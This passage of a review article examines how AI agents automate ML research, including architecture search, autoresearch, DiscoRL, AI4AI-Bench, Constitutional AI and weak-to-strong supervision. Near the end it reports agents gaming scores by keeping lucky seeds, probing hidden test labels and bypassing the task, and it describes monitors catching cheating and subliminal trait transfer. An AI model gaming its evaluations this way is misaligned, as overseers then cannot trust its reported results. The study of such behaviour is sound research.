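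The best of the agents' five designs scored an average of 0.97 points above DeltaNet, nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a leading human design. But this average includes benchmarks that had guided the search, on which the best model gained 1.52 points. It gained 0.25 points on the six benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The average gains across all five designs were 0.77 and 0.29 points, respectively. Mamba2 scored 0.13 points below DeltaNet on the six new benchmarks, so the agents' designs still compare well with it. Differences this small may be weak evidence of which design is better, though, since Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it overall in the same comparison.

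For the data task, the agents wrote cleaning instructions for different categories of academic text. A language model compared 50 documents before and after cleaning and gave marks out of ten, but the agents got no feedback from training. Xu and colleagues then trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the original text and one on the cleaned text, each for 500 billion tokens. Cleaning raised the average score across 18 benchmarks from 40.17 to 44.13. DCLM, the best of the other collections compared, reached 42.42.

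Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of that gain. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the score rose from 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.1%. The other three also started near chance. The remaining 14 tests gained only 0.6 points on average. Cleaner text may have taught the model more facts, but it may also have helped it learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, which would raise all four scores together.

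The third task was to improve GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same problem. After 300 rounds, ten new algorithms had beaten GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three gave significant improvements on a 14-billion-parameter model in every subject tested. The best raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 20.0% to 31.7%, a gain equivalent to 3.5 of its 30 problems, and accuracy on a set of 500 easier problems from 82.0% to 85.6%. The search selected the algorithms using mathematics benchmarks, so the tests in other subjects are better evidence.

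One of the successful algorithms compares answers in pairs instead of with the group's average:

```
GRPO:       advantageᵢ = ( rᵢ − average r ) / spread of r
pairwise:   advantageᵢ = average over the other answers j of tanh( rᵢ − rⱼ )
```

The pairwise formula is less new than it looks when rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because it gives nearly the same values as subtracting the average reward. If one answer in four is right, the formula gives it 0.76 and each wrong answer −0.25, while subtracting the average gives 0.75 and −0.25. In that case, the main change from GRPO is dropping the division by the spread of the rewards. The algorithm also changes how far one update may move the model and randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens, and these two changes may explain more of the gain.

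Human knowledge shaped this search too, though no longer as a fixed list of options. Xu and colleagues gave the system about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient attention. They traced 51.7% of the architectures to those notes, 38.2% to the system's own earlier results and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet, the share from the system's own results rose to 44.8% and the share from new ideas fell to 6.6%. The agents were therefore learning from experiments, but their original ideas succeeded less often than ideas from the other two sources.

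### One file, one score, five minutes

A much simpler system attracted more attention. In March 2026, Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, released a small training setup for agents to improve overnight. Andrej Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI. The setup has three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the evaluation. The agent may not change it.
- `train.py` contains the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
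- `program.md` contains the instructions, which a person writes.

The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise, and it repeats this cycle about twelve times an hour. The fixed training time makes large and small models comparable, but it also favours changes that help early in training.

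Karpathy used an AI agent to run about 700 experiments in two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the agent found 20 improvements, and that applying them all to a larger model shortened its training by 11%. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent found, for example, that the attention calculation was missing a multiplier, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully.

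The transfer to a larger model matters because autoresearch scores every edit on the same text. With 700 experiments, some edits will score well by luck, and the loop itself has no held-out set to detect them. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, which accepts a change only if it also improves a second test. The system had the best final score on all six of the paper's tasks, with more than 2.5 times the average gain of two commercial coding agents. But the second test is in effect another development set, because the system uses it to decide which changes to accept.

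### Classical optimisers on the same task

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was just AutoML, the automated tuning that companies had used for years. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) side with the critics on this point in *AI4AI-Bench*, which presents a benchmark where agents rewrite training algorithms. They cite a controlled comparison in which classical optimisers outperformed the agent's edits.

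Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They automatically extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, including the number of layers, four learning rates and the pattern of short- and long-range attention. They chose a range for each setting by hand. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one processor and repeated every search three times.

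Two of the classical methods, TPE and CMA-ES, did especially well. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, estimates which values are common among good trials and rare among bad ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps shifting and reshaping it towards the best results. The table shows the average best score, the standard deviation over the three searches, and the share of trials that ran out of memory. Karpathy's original settings score about 0.991.

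| Method | What it can change | Best bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All of `train.py` | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All of `train.py` | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
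| Claude Opus 4.6 | All of `train.py` | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Code editing with Qwen, an open model of 27 billion parameters, clearly lost to TPE on average. Claude Opus 4.6 beat CMA-ES on average and trailed TPE by 0.0002, a difference with a standard error of about 0.0019. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even frontier models fail to close the gap, but in their results Opus and TPE are tied. Stronger models have appeared since, and the agents in this test had no tools. They received the code and the history in a prompt and returned a new file, so they could not look up papers or investigate a failure.

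Still, the tie weakens the claim that writing code is a far more powerful kind of search, because TPE uses no knowledge of language models and could change only 14 values. The search method also mattered here, unlike in the DARTS menu, since random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement.

The last row of the table comes from Centaur, a hybrid by Ferreira and colleagues that got the best score in the study even though it could not write new code. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and on 30% of them a language model receives the optimiser's internal state and may override the proposal. In one case the language model replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched every layer to short-range attention to save memory. Giving the language model 80% of the trials made the results worse in tests with two smaller models.

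### Whether open-ended editing does more than tuning

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. In the part of the record that Li analysed, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and the other settings explained the remaining 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choices.

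However, these agents chose from 108,000 predefined combinations of components and training options. The 94% partly reflects how bad some of the options were, since one of the six pretrained networks for reading the video frames never scored above 0.556. The comparison with random search is also uneven, because Li started counting the agents' 50 experiments after fixing the last of several bugs, when the agents had already run more than 7,000 others. The study is good evidence that agents can choose well among architectures, but it does not test what they gain from writing their own.

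Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, let agents edit the code on three tasks that already had strong public recipes. Each agent had a speciality, and on the photograph classification task one worked only on augmentation. (In the AutoTrainess experiments on post-training, agents seldom used augmentation when left to choose for themselves.) Over 1,197 trials, the agents improved all three recipes. They cut the photograph classifier's training time by 4.6%, reduced a small language model's bits per byte by 0.8%, and raised another language model's benchmark score from 0.162 to 0.224.

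Only 157 of the trials, or 13.1%, were explicitly about architecture. Ning and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on changes that go beyond numbers, because other specialists sometimes rewrote the program's structure too. In their main example, from the third task, an agent found that mixing short- and long-range attention forced some layers to use slow software, so it switched every layer to long-range attention. Training ran faster, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text.

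The diagnosis required reading code, which a classical optimiser such as TPE cannot do. But long-range attention in every layer was one of the options in Ferreira and colleagues' 14-setting menu, so such an optimiser could have found a very similar change by trial and error. The agents' advantage was knowing why the change worked and what to do next. A shared record of earlier trials helped them in a control experiment on the first language model. With the record, 200 attempts cut the bits per byte by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% without it, although Ning and colleagues ran each version only once.

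Open-ended editing has therefore found the missing multiplier in Karpathy's code and produced ASI-Evolve's gated attention layers, which tuning the original programs' settings could not have done. Most of these changes recombine known techniques, as Ning and colleagues say of their own agents. There is less evidence that such changes are worth more than good tuning. In the one direct comparison, the strongest agent's edits tied with tuning. ASI-Evolve's layers beat the standard DeltaNet, but Xu and colleagues do not report tuning DeltaNet's own settings for 1,773 rounds. The layers gained only 0.25 points on new benchmarks, and a DeltaNet tuned that much might have matched them.

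## Rewriting the learning rule

A trainer can adjust a number in the learning rule or change the rule itself (its objective or update formula). Classical search programs are already good at adjusting numbers, so finding a better rule is the harder test for an AI trainer.

### Numbers and rules

Chi and colleagues define a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm, for example its loss or its update. A learner with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − 1)² shows the difference. Suppose somebody adds a term λθ² to the loss, which penalises large parameters as the last term in AlphaZero's loss does:

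```
original rule:    θ′ = θ − η · 2(θ − 1)                  settles at θ = 1
with new term:    θ′ = θ − η · ( 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ )        settles at θ = 1 / (1 + λ)
```

Starting from 0, one step of the original rule takes θ to 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and to 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.2. θ ends up at 1 in both cases, so changing the learning rate changes the speed of training but not its result. Adding the new term with λ = 0.25 changes what the learner is trained to become, because θ then ends up at 0.8 with either learning rate.

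Tuning can still have a larger effect than changing the rule. Once the term is in the loss, changing λ is tuning, and raising it from 0.25 to 1 moves the end point from 0.8 to 0.5, further than adding the term did. The distinction also depends on the starting code, because if the program already contained the term with λ set to 0, switching it on would be tuning. The distinction is useful because an optimiser such as TPE can find a good λ but cannot add the term. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the learning rule, since a single line can replace the rule and an edit of a thousand lines may not affect it.

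### Rules with parameters of their own

One way to automate the design of a rule is to make the rule a model. A learned optimiser replaces the gradient step with a network m, which has its own parameters φ:

```
ordinary step:        θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)
learned optimiser:    θ′ = θ + m( ∇L(θ), earlier gradients; φ )
```

An outer loop then adjusts φ so that learners trained this way reach a lower loss. Researchers did this in 2016, and in 2017 others used reinforcement learning to generate update equations. In 2020 AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and in 2023 a search over short programs found Lion, a new update formula. Chi and colleagues, who recount this history, note that each method searched a compact space and used short test tasks.

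A learned optimiser usually does not change the objective. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) explains that OPEN, for example, adapts its updates to gradient statistics and the progress of training, but uses a standard loss written by people. This is a serious limit in reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies the right action for each situation and much of the design work is deciding what to train the learner towards. For example, people decided that AlphaZero's network should learn to predict the result of the game.

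*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) tried to learn that choice too, with a rule that covered both what the learner predicts and how it learns from the predictions. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) still described attempts to discover such algorithms with little built-in structure as unsuccessful. Its own method learned one function inside a known family of algorithms. The researchers then studied that function and wrote a new formula by hand.

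### How DiscoRL learns a learning rule

Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) published a much more successful attempt in Nature. In their method, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network sets the targets that a game-playing learner trains towards.

The learner takes in the current state of the game and returns π, the probability of each action, along with two lists of numbers, y and z. The list y depends only on the state, while z also depends on the action. Nobody defined what the numbers in these lists should mean, but the learner also makes two predictions with fixed meanings, one of which is the value of each action.

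The meta-network receives a short stretch of play, consisting of the learner's outputs at each moment, the rewards, and whether the game ended. It works through the stretch backwards, so its target for one moment can take account of what happened afterwards. It returns targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the learner takes gradient steps on this loss:

```
loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + losses for the two fixed predictions
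```

D measures how far an output is from its target. Suppose the learner gives "left" and "right" 50% each, and the meta-network's target is 20% and 80%. D is then 0.19, and it falls to zero as the learner's probabilities approach the target. An ordinary algorithm would calculate the targets with a formula.

At first the meta-network's parameters φ are random, so its targets are useless. It improves by a meta-gradient like the one DataRater uses for documents:

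```
φ′ = φ + β · (change in θ per change in φ) × (change in reward J per change in θ)
```

Training raises one of the meta-network's parameters if a higher value would have made a learner jump more often and jumping more often earns more points. The computer calculates this effect through a series of the learner's updates and averages it over many learners, each in its own game. New learners regularly replace old ones, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as experts.

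DeepMind discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The finished Disco103 has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103* (Asystemoffields), a version of the rule for other researchers to use. These parameters stay fixed while new learners train, but the rule keeps a memory of each learner's earlier updates. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) erased that memory after every update in a simple ball-catching game. Learners did well with the memory when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but without it they did well only from 1 to 1,000.

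### How well the discovered rule works

By convention, Atari scores are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its results on 57 Atari games, higher than every published rule designed by people. But the meta-gradient had been raising scores on those same games while the rule was being developed, so the result doesn't show how well Disco57 does on other games.

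The results on unseen benchmarks are better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, which was not used to discover it, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it on every other benchmark reported. On two benchmarks not used for discovery, Disco103 reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. More varied environments therefore seem to produce a better rule, although discovering Disco103 also took about twice as much computing (2,048 of Google's AI chip cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 for 64 hours).

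Outside tests on small problems are more mixed. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small networks on six standard tasks, using either Disco103 or DQN, a well-known algorithm designed by people. DQN had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103 on two, though one of Disco103's leads was well within the variation between runs. Luo found that Disco103 did better than DQN on a continuous ball-catching task (0.94 to 0.77) and worse on a tracking task (0.73 to 0.96). The learners in these tests trained for at most a few million steps, while DeepMind's practice learners trained for between 20 and 200 million. The results suggest that Disco103 is not a better choice for every task.

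Gaspard also repeated the discovery process on a small scale, replacing the video games with sixteen games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. The new rule trained better learners than its random starting version on all 26 games tested, but it did worse than DQN on all six standard tasks. This was a single discovery run, but it suggests that a computer could generate the practice environments too. Gaspard still designed the family of games and screened out those in which learning gave no advantage.

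DeepMind's researchers also designed much of the system by hand. They chose the environments, and the games supplied the rewards. They designed the learner's architecture, gave it outputs called y and z, chose what the meta-network could read, and wrote the form of the loss and the procedure for training the meta-network. The discovered rule can give y a meaning that nobody planned. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions carried information about coming large rewards and about how varied the learner's future actions would be. But the meta-gradient improves the rule by making small adjustments to numbers, so it cannot give the learner a new kind of output or the meta-network a new kind of input.

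DiscoRL can therefore be described as either tuning a rule or changing it. Its discovery process tuned 754,778 numbers, and this changed the learner's whole objective. Calling it a changed rule seems more useful for judging a trainer, because the learner's objective came from the search and no person wrote it.

### Ten algorithms to improve in four hours

An agent can change the form of a learning rule directly because it edits code. AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how well agents do this. It consists of ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm and a fixed starting model.

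The agent has four hours on one graphics processor, an Nvidia B300. It can read and rewrite the code, run experiments, and check a development score that takes little compute, all without limit during that time. Only the code carries over to a clean copy of the system, which runs it from the beginning for up to twelve hours. A hidden evaluator then scores the last three checkpoints and keeps the best result. Two of the tasks, averaging existing models and removing parameters from a model, involve no training in their original form.

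The agent never sees its final score, but on some tasks it sees part of the test. For example, 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs in the reward-model test are also its development set.

Chi and colleagues convert the ten different measures to one scale. An uninformative model, such as one that guesses, gets 0. The original algorithm gets 0.1, and the best value the measure allows gets 1.0:

```
below the original:    score = 0.1 × (result − uninformative) / (original − uninformative)
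above the original:    score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (optimum − original)
```

The original algorithm for Sokoban produces a model that solves 17.0% of the puzzles. A model trained with one agent's version solved 54.9%, which is 46% of the way from 17.0% to 100%, and the agent's version scored 0.51.

The researchers tested six systems at different levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The table shows the original result, the best of the 29 configurations, and the average score on the common scale, where an attempt that produced no usable model scores 0.

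| Task | Measure | Original | Best | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a code model | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Training a small model on a larger one's guidance | Competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.09 |
| Training a reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.10 |
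| Preference optimisation | Prompts with all instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.19 |
| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.17 |
| Making a model forget chosen facts | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Generating molecules | Loss on test data (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.09 |
| Averaging 72 image models | Pictures classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
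| Removing 70% of a language model's parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.33 |

The mean score over all attempts was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, a sixth of the way from the original algorithms to the optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 0.191. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original, including 19 that produced no model. Much of the success came from Sokoban and parameter removal, and the average on the other eight tasks was 0.12.

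Some of the gains may also come from extra computing. The original Sokoban recipe finishes in 46 minutes, but an agent's version could train for twelve hours, and agents had instructions to use the time. The original method of removing parameters does no training, while the submission that Chi and colleagues describe in detail followed the removal with two stages of training. That submission lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about 13. Such submissions do improve the final model, but they don't show that the new rule learns more from the same amount of computing.

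### Whether changing the rule caused the gains

Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in 280 submissions, which excluded those from one system, Kimi K3. It found nothing to classify in 17. Of the other 263, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate, or which checkpoints it kept. The remaining 122 changed how the model learns, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

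"How the model learns" is broader here than the learning rule, since it includes new training data and new sources of feedback as well as changes to the loss and the update. Only 87 submissions changed the loss. The perfect scores on Sokoban came from replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. Agents generated puzzles, labelled every step with its best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. This is an established technique, and it requires a way to find the best move, which most tasks lack.

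The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it could have causes other than the change of rule. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems more often changed how the model learns. Those systems might have scored higher anyway. Some tasks also leave more room for improvement than others. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so that one task accounts for nearly half of the gap. The average was still higher with a changed rule within four of the five models compared, which makes it less likely that differences between models explain the whole gap. A proper test would give the same agent the same task many times, and at random either forbid or require a change to the loss.

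Varying the reasoning effort setting comes closer to an experiment, because the agent's underlying model stays the same. The share of submissions that changed how the trained model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents willing to attempt such changes.

Their data don't establish this, because more effort changed several things at once. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the only ones with the lowest setting, the typical number of evaluations in the four hours rose from 4 to 16 and the number of edited lines from 18 to 246. Agents at the lowest setting also failed to produce a model more often. Without those failures, the mean rises from 0.118 to 0.199, so about a fifth of the gain came from failing less often.

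Higher effort settings did not help every model. Claude Opus 5 averaged between 0.27 and 0.29 at its three lowest settings, and 0.19 and 0.23 at its two highest. The decline comes entirely from Sokoban, a puzzle game, where it scored 1.0 at each of the lower settings and less than 0.2 at the higher ones. Each configuration had only one attempt at each task, so a single decision about Sokoban can change the order of the results.

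### Whether 1.0 is a fair target

The optimum is the best value that the measure allows in principle, which is often far beyond what any algorithm could reach. A score of 1.0 for parameter removal requires a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of the test text with certainty. On the code task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would have to solve all 175 competition problems after at most twelve hours of training. In the model-averaging task, one agent compared five ways of combining or choosing models, and the best reached 70.25% accuracy on its development images. That accuracy would score only 0.15 in the final test, so an agent could be close to the practical limit and still appear to have achieved very little. Sokoban is the only task on which any agent reached 1.0.

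A high score is not always a success either. The image generator's reward during training comes from a fixed aesthetic model, and the optimum is the highest score that same model can give. If an agent's version triples the score, the generator may be producing pictures that score well because of flaws in the model.

The scale also gives little weight to losses. A useless model scores 0 and the original algorithm scores 0.1, so one large gain can outweigh many failures. The mean can therefore be above 0.1 even though 43% of the attempts made things worse.

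The fixed optimum is still useful for tracking progress because it stays the same as agents improve, and models stronger than those tested have already appeared. But it can't show how agents compare with researchers. Chi and colleagues did not give the ten tasks to human experts, so nobody knows whether a skilled person with the same four hours would average 0.2 or 0.6.

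## Supplying the labels and rewards

An AI can also help train a model without changing the training recipe, by judging the model's outputs. A program can check a mathematics answer or a Sokoban solution, but it can't tell whether advice about a quarrel with a landlord is any good. Developers used to pay people to say which of two such answers was better, and now an AI often does this instead. This is supervision only in a narrow sense, because the recipe still determines how the AI's judgments are used.

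### From written principles to a reward

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a helpful model that also tended to help with harmful requests. They wrote 16 short principles, most of them about avoiding harm, and trained a new model in four steps:

1. The helpful model answers a provocative request, such as one for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times over. Fine-tuning a base model on the rewritten answers produces the learner.
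2. The learner writes two answers, A and B, to each provocative request. Another language model reads both answers along with a principle, and returns the probability p that A is better.
3. These comparisons train a reward model, a network that gives any single answer a score, r.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the learner with this score as the reward.

In step 3, the usual loss compares the two scores with the AI's verdict:

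```
P(A better) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r_B − r_A ) )
loss        = −p log P(A better) − (1 − p) log P(B better)
```

Suppose the AI gives A an 80% chance of being better, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. Those scores imply a 62% chance, and the loss is 0.57. Training moves the scores apart until A leads by 1.39, which implies an 80% chance and lowers the loss to its minimum of 0.50.

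Bai and colleagues trained a model using 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Human testers found it less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because testers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

People still made the training decisions. Bai and colleagues chose the principles, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests. The researchers also responded to two problems that the AI supplying the labels had no way to notice. When training went on too long, the learner began telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any provocation, so the researchers rewrote some of the principles. The labeling AI's verdicts became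 overconfident when it reasoned step by step first, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

A shorter procedure, now common, needs no separate reward model because GRPO can use an AI judge's scores directly. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, name AI judges and GRPO as two methods that much of post-training relies on. People usually write the judge's instructions too, although Ding and colleagues' agents designed a reward themselves.

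### Weak supervisors and stronger learners

An AI judge is easiest to trust when it is more capable than the learner. To find out whether a weaker supervisor can also be useful, researchers measure how much of the gap between the two models training recovers:

```
share of gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)
```

The ceiling is the stronger model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the stronger model reaches 75% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75 of the gap. If it had copied all the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, it would have recovered none of the gap. The measure magnifies noise when the gap is small. With 1,000 test questions, the 75% score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.07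 of the gap.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the gap between the small model's performance and the larger model's performance when trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the larger model recovered over 20% of that gap even when the small model was very weak, and the largest models often recovered more than half.

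Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong base model already has much of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. As evidence, they found that larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. They also added a term to the loss that rewards the learner for confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest learner, the term raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

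The results were weakest on the task closest to AI feedback, learning which of two chatbot answers people preferred, where the larger model recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that their tests may be too easy, because the base models had been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks. A future model with abilities beyond any human's would have no human examples of those abilities to learn from.

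### Nine agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents designed the training methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a base model with 4 billion. The main task was again to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap.

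Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They wrote their own code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and returned only the share of the gap that each method recovered. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

One of the methods, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as an unreliable report. It combines the label with the learner's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained learner gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples like this:

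```
P(A better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61
```

The method therefore still favors A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 0.21 and the method would switch to B. The learner trains on these corrected labels, and the method then uses the learner's improved predictions to correct the labels again.

The 97% is a development score, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the result each time. Tests on other subjects are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The code result was about twice the best result from human tuning. Another leading method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the learner worse on code. In these tests the researchers adjusted the methods' settings but did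 not change the methods.

The comparison with people is also uneven. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. People also helped the agents by giving each a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the researchers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric.

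The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and had the learner choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

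Wen and colleagues then tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model had only weak preferences between the answers in this data. Under the formula above, if the learner gives each answer 50%, the combined probability always favours the supervisor's choice, so the method corrects nothing. The researchers tested only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences, so a better one might still work.

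### A slightly weaker model trains a stronger one

The supervisor in this experiment was weak, but Claude Opus 4.6, which designed the training, was far more capable than the learner. An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to a weaker AI training a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

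Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%, so Sonnet 5 achieved 90% of the released model's improvement. But Sonnet 5 optimised its data against the audit used to score it, and Anthropic's own training has to cover many behaviours that the audit leaves out. The two models were also close in ability.

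In the main part of the study, agents built on Opus 4.8 developed training methods for much smaller models. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A supervisor can pass on more than the labels appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's preferences from unrelated data, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. One model, the source, receives a prompt stating that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that is not a number. A second model, the learner, trains on what remains without seeing the prompt, and afterwards it may name the cat as its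 favourite animal.

The original explanation assumes that both models start from the same parameters, θ₀. According to *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output of the source moves the learner towards the source on average. A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Let Δ be the small change that gave the source its preference, and let J contain the slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. If the learner minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the source's, then to a first approximation:

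```
source's parameters:       θ₀ + Δ
learner's first step:      η JᵀJΔ
overlap of step and Δ:     Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²  ≥ 0
```

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the learner against the source's change, even when the outputs are numbers and the change was about cats. The argument fails if the learner starts from different parameters than the source did, because the difference between the two models' outputs then no longer comes only from the source's change.

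In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. They used base models with 160 million parameters and compared each learner with control learners trained on numbers from a source with no added preference.

| What the source and learner share | Runs that beat every control | Typical rise in the preference in those runs |
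|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

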